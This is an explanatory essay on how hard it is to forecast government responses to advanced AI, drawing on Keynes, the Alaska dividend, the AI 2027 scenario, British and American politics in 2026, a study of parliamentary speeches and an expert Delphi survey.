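In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century, living standards in leading countries would be four to eight times higher and a 15-hour work week would be enough. Incomes have grown about as much as he predicted, but Americans with jobs still work around 35 hours a week on average. People used much of their new wealth to buy more things, and many had little choice over their hours. Human-level AI would remove one obstacle to shorter hours, since employers would no longer need people's labor.

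The strongest case for optimism starts with health. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, perhaps preventing most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. Amodei's company sells AI, but the benefit would be enormous even if he were only half right. People would also escape much boring, painful and dangerous work.

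Sharing the wealth could be cheap. American output is about $90,000 per person each year. If it grew tenfold, a 10% tax could pay everyone $90,000 a year and still leave nine times today's output. Tenfold growth would take about 17 years at the 15% annual rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and about 67 years at the 3.5% that economists expected even with rapid progress in AI.

There is also some evidence that people cope well with unearned money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players years after they had played and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less. Most winners had kept working, so the study supports hopes for abundance more than hopes for leisure. Retired people are better evidence on leisure, since many enjoy decades without a job.

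A society made rich by automation could afford to support everyone, but people would still have to vote for that support. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money set aside for the dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a new governor who had promised much larger dividends, but the legislature did not pay them in full. Shares that citizens owned outright would be harder to cut than an annual payment, and a government could distribute them while it still needed its citizens' work.

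## Why government responses are hard to forecast

Alaska's dividend has depended on who was governor and how much the legislature would pay, and most forecasts about AI depend on similar political decisions. Forecasters often leave these decisions out. When the AI Futures Project forecasts dates for superhuman AI, for example, it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Such assumptions make forecasting easier, but governments are almost certain to change their policies over ten or twenty years, and it is very hard to predict how.

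### Forecasts that change what they predict

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody took precautions. The estimate helped persuade the government to order a lockdown a week later. Far fewer people died in the first wave, but the estimate was for a country that took no precautions, so the lower death toll does not show that it was wrong.

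Warnings about AI can also lead governments to prevent the predicted harm, which makes the warnings look wrong. Suppose ministers believe a forecast that AI will put two million people out of work, and they pay firms to keep their staff. If the payments prevent the job losses, critics will call the forecast alarmist.

Forecasters cannot easily allow for the effect of their own forecasts on governments. For example, a disaster might have a 40% chance of happening if the government ignores it. If ministers prepare more when the published forecast, p, is higher, the real chance might become 0.4 × (1 − p). A forecast of 40% would then lower the real chance to 24%, while a forecast of 24% would leave it at about 30%. Only a forecast of about 29% would turn out to be right. To find that number, a forecaster would have to know how strongly ministers react to forecasts, and nobody knows this.

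Some forecasts make the outcome they predict more likely. If two governments each expect the other to reject a treaty, neither may bother to propose one. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, suspect that talk of an AI race works this way, because officials who believe in the race stop considering any policy that might lose it.

### Long delays and sudden changes

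Policy also tends to stay much the same for years and then change abruptly, as the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). One reason is that a government can attend to only a few problems at once, so it ignores small signs of trouble until something forces it to look.

When a shock comes, legislators often turn to a bill that already exists. Senator Estes Kefauver had struggled to get a drug law through Congress until 1962, when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then passed the law within months. The law required companies to prove that a new drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. A forecaster can list the existing AI bills but can't know when a shock will come or which bill it will help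 pass.

### The lack of a precedent

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. For AI, the answer depends on which earlier technology they choose.

| Technology | Starting point | Early national measure in the United States | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Scientists announce Dolly the sheep, February 1997 | Ban on federal money for human cloning, March 1997 | Less than two weeks |
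| Nuclear weapons | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | One year |
| Gene splicing | First experiments, 1973 | Safety guidelines for federally funded research, 1976 | Three years |
| Cars | Ford's Model T, 1908 | Federal vehicle safety law, 1966 | 58 years |

Earlier technologies, such as cars, could not do the work of the officials who regulated them. Human-level AI could help a ministry draft a law in a day instead of a year. It could also write thousands of persuasive letters against that law, or advise the minister on whether to regulate AI at all. Governments might therefore act much faster than they did on cars, or find it much harder to act independently.

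### What this does to long-range forecasts

If a government had, hypothetically, a 15% chance each year of making a major change to its AI policy, the chance of no major change would be 44% over five years, 20% over ten and about 2% by 2050. A forecast for 2050 that assumes policy stays the same would then almost certainly describe a future that doesn't happen.

The difficulty of predicting a government response matters only if the response would affect the thing being forecast. A duty to report incidents would probably have little effect on when human-level AI arrives, while an international pause could have a large one. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance by 2032 without a pause and 20% with one. If a pause has a 25% chance, the overall figure is 50%, a fairly small adjustment because the pause is unlikely.

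Forecasts about jobs are less reliable, because taxes and benefits affect employment directly. If a government introduced a generous basic income in 2035, many people might stop looking for work even if AI had not taken their jobs. The labour force participation rate would then fall, and a forecaster who had predicted a fall because of automation would seem to be right, even though the basic income had caused it. A better forecast would give one figure for current policy and another for each large reform that is reasonably likely.

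### *AI 2027*'s picture of government

*AI 2027* lets policy change over the course of its forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and wrote officials' reactions into the story. The table compares some of these reactions with events up to early December 2026.

| In the scenario | What has happened |
|---|---|
| In late 2026, the Pentagon quietly starts buying AI directly from the leading company | The Pentagon has had a public dispute with Anthropic over a contract |
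| In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | AI has become an issue in the midterm elections |
| In early 2027, AI rises from fifth to second among the White House's priorities, but the president decides against nationalising the leading company | President Trump has ordered voluntary reviews of new models |
| In 2027, Britain's AI institute does not know about models that the company uses only internally | The institute has warned the prime minister that companies are using AI to build AI |
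| In October 2027, a leak causes a public backlash, and the government joins a committee that oversees the company | Not due yet |

In the scenario, the president, a few advisers and one company make the important decisions, most of them in secret. Congress mainly gets involved late, by issuing subpoenas, and the midterms play no real part. In reality, the argument became public much earlier, partly because companies and outside evaluators published evidence about AI's role in AI research. But most of the scenario's political events are set in 2027, and a government could still become more secretive as AI becomes more important to its armed forces.

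The scenario seems right that leaders pay more attention to AI once their own officials show them what it can do. The clearest example so far is from the UK government rather than the US government.

### Britain in 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July and became Britain's sixth prime minister in a decade (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham’s cabinet*). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that he wanted to concentrate on the cost of living, regional power and social care. AI did not look like one of his main concerns. He abolished the three-year-old science and technology department and divided its work among several others.

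Burnham also raised AI's status in some ways. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began attending Cabinet, though not as a full cabinet minister. The AI Security Institute moved to a new department that serves the prime minister. A few days later the government launched an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Observers could not tell whether AI had become more important or no longer had anyone in charge of it. Ball quotes the technology consultant Rachel Coldicutt, who predicted that technology policy would "recede" while ministers worked on online safety and foreign investment.

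In October the AI Security Institute was still proposing to work with companies on better practices, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that ministers were also preparing a Budget with £120 million for the institute.

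The tone changed within a few days at the end of November. On Friday 27 November, attackers hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. On Sunday, the institute's directors sent Burnham a letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on Monday (Liaison Committee, 2026, *Oral evidence*).

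The letter gave evidence from the companies. For example, OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The directors also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

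Burnham told the MPs that people must remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for an international agreement:

1. **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks:** outside experts, who might work inside the laboratories, can verify that developers are managing the risks.
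4. **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He hopes other countries will agree to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. The government is giving AI more attention and diplomatic effort, but for now none of this forces a company to do anything. Burnham asked developers to be open and offered them the institute's help with testing.

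When he did turn to legislation, he used a bill already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make hospitals, power companies and other essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill did not cover government services such as the one the attackers had just hit, so ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

The UK government has mainly responded to AI's effects on jobs with research and training. In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a minister says the Budget gave another £23 million to the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on employment, growth and living standards. The minister also mentions free AI courses and new apprenticeships. These measures are cheap and would be useful under almost any forecast, but they would do little for someone who lost a job next year and could not find another.

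### The United States in 2026

In early June, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new advanced models. Days later, six House members from both parties released a 269-page draft law that would bar states for three years from enforcing their own laws on the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

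Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A catastrophe would mean more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, a month-long violation would cost about $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

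Some safety groups opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now leads one of them, argued that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a national maximum, and that states have often acted on technology when Congress has not. If human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the three years covered by the draft could be when state laws matter most, though the sponsors could reply that three years is a short time.

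By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Late that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) found that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Investigations are much easier to predict than laws because a majority can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement.

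Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass a law over the president's veto. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) therefore hopes for light regulation that both sides can accept. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the mixture of state laws. Both outcomes are possible because so much depends on whether the president vetoes a bill.

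### Who foresaw these moves

Coldicutt's prediction was wrong about AI, which was at the centre of British politics four months later. She had reasoned sensibly from the government's stated priorities. The Straits Times reported that Burnham himself called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July.

Parts of the British response were easier to foresee. Britain was already due to lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham had said in September that he would put AI at the top of its agenda. A forecaster could have expected an international initiative, but not the cyberattack on the benefits system three days before he announced the initiative's principles.

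People who expected the US Congress to do very little before the midterms were right. Predictions of inaction are often right over a few months, but they give a government little help in judging when inaction will end.

### What members of parliament say about AI and jobs

Parliamentary debates give some idea of which policies parties might choose. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to find speeches that linked the technology to work. They gave the model the text and instructions but not the speaker's party. On a sample of 538 speeches, the model's relevance classifications matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

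The study found 5,317 speeches about AI and work. Their share rose from about one speech in 520 in 2023 to one in 175 in early 2026, so the subject was growing quickly but still minor. The table shows what the speakers wanted governments to do.

| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Help AI spread | 55.2% | Investment, infrastructure, support for firms |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% | Limits on surveillance at work, robot taxes |
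| Train people | 20.6% | Retraining, AI courses |
| Compensate them | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours |

Even the second row is less about protecting workers than it seems. Its largest topic, at 36%, was copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media, while its smallest, at 13%, included software that manages workers.

Parties mostly disagreed about whether AI was a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called it a threat to work, whereas liberal, conservative and radical-right speeches mentioned opportunities at least 80% of the time. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Parties in government were also somewhat more positive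 about AI than parties in opposition.

A forecaster could use these patterns to roughly guess what a change of government would do. The British answer about jobs fits them, since it came from a governing social-democratic party seven months after the data end and offered research and training but no new income support. But the study covers speeches rather than laws, and it stops before the events that made AI so prominent in the autumn. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could make compensation more popular. If so, the 2.3% figure is of little use for predicting politics after such losses, because it was measured before them.

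### What the public wants

People have wanted stricter rules for years. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults and 56% of AI experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Gallup reported the same year that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In Britain, a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

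Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety despite majority support, so such support is a poor guide to when a government will act. How much people care may be a better guide. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters told NBC's exit poll in November 2026 that AI and data centres weighed heavily on them. That result gives politicians a reason to act but little guidance on what to do, because someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of losing control of AI would give the same answer.

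### What 29 European experts expected

Ojanen and colleagues surveyed specialists using a Policy Delphi, which has several rounds and is meant to bring out disagreements about policy rather than produce a single forecast. In April 2024 they invited 203 people who worked on European AI policy. In the first round, 22 people answered questions about how likely and how desirable various developments were. In the second, 19 people, including 12 from the first round, judged more specific policies. Very few of the 29 participants were from industry.

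| Development | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation | 81% | 0% |
| Robust global AI governance exists by 2030 | 28% | 86% |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between what experts want and what they expect. The experts also wanted citizens to have more say in AI policy but doubted it would happen.

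Most respondents (84%) thought it important for regulators to have enough resources to keep European rules from becoming outdated. They gave less weight to two methods the EU favours: definitions that do not depend on a particular technology, and "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision. The AI Office's shortage of experts in 2026 suggests that their concern about resources was justified.

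The panel also doubted that governments would severely restrict large models within a few years. The panel has been right so far, but this is weak evidence of foresight. While 41% chose "unlikely", that word might mean 5% to one person and 35% to another. Another 41% chose the neutral answer, which can't be scored.

### Comparing ways to forecast policy

| Method | What it has got right | Main weakness |
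|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | European experts doubted that governments would soon restrict large models | Vague answers, and panels that may share the same outlook |
| Forecasting tournaments | Political questions with deadlines within about a year | Few clear questions about the distant future |
| Scenarios | *AI 2027* had leaders taking AI more seriously after their officials saw new evidence | One detailed story out of many possible ones |
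| Policy exercises | An American exercise in 2019 exposed problems that appeared in the COVID-19 pandemic | The players may not behave as real leaders would |
| Pre-agreed triggers | American unemployment benefits can last longer without a new law | Legislators can cancel them |

Forecasting tournaments avoid vague answers by asking participants for the probability of an event with a clear deadline, such as Congress suspending state AI laws before the midterms. Organisers often grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 10% would score 0.01 if Congress passed no such law by the deadline.

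A forecaster can score well and still fail to predict sudden changes. If a government makes one major change in ten years, a forecaster who gives it a 0% chance every year gets an average Brier score of 0.10, and one who says 10% every year gets 0.09. Both scores look good, but neither forecaster could have told a minister which year to prepare for.

Political forecasts also get worse the further ahead they look. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied predictions by 284 experts and found that they did little better than simple rules, such as assuming no change. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked expert forecasts made up to 25 years ahead and report that specialists beat other experts on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.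 Some long-range political questions are therefore easier to forecast than others, but nobody yet knows whether AI policy is one of the easier ones.

Exercises are better at showing whether a government could carry out its plans. In 2019, American officials practised their response to an imaginary flu pandemic that began in China. Agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states had trouble getting supplies. Both problems returned in 2020, because it is much easier to find a weakness than to get someone to pay for fixing it. Britain may have done better in November 2026. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that officials had rehearsed for an attack like the one on the benefits system, so they quickly took services offline and kept payments going. That is his own account, and people still could not make new claims online.

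A government's response is predictable if it sticks to a trigger it has already agreed to, but governments have a mixed record of doing so when the trigger becomes unpopular. In 1997, Congress passed a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. It then passed 17 laws between 2003 and 2014 to stop the cuts, and abolished the formula in 2015. A trigger that pays people who have lost their jobs would probably last longer than one that stops a popular AI model from going on sale.
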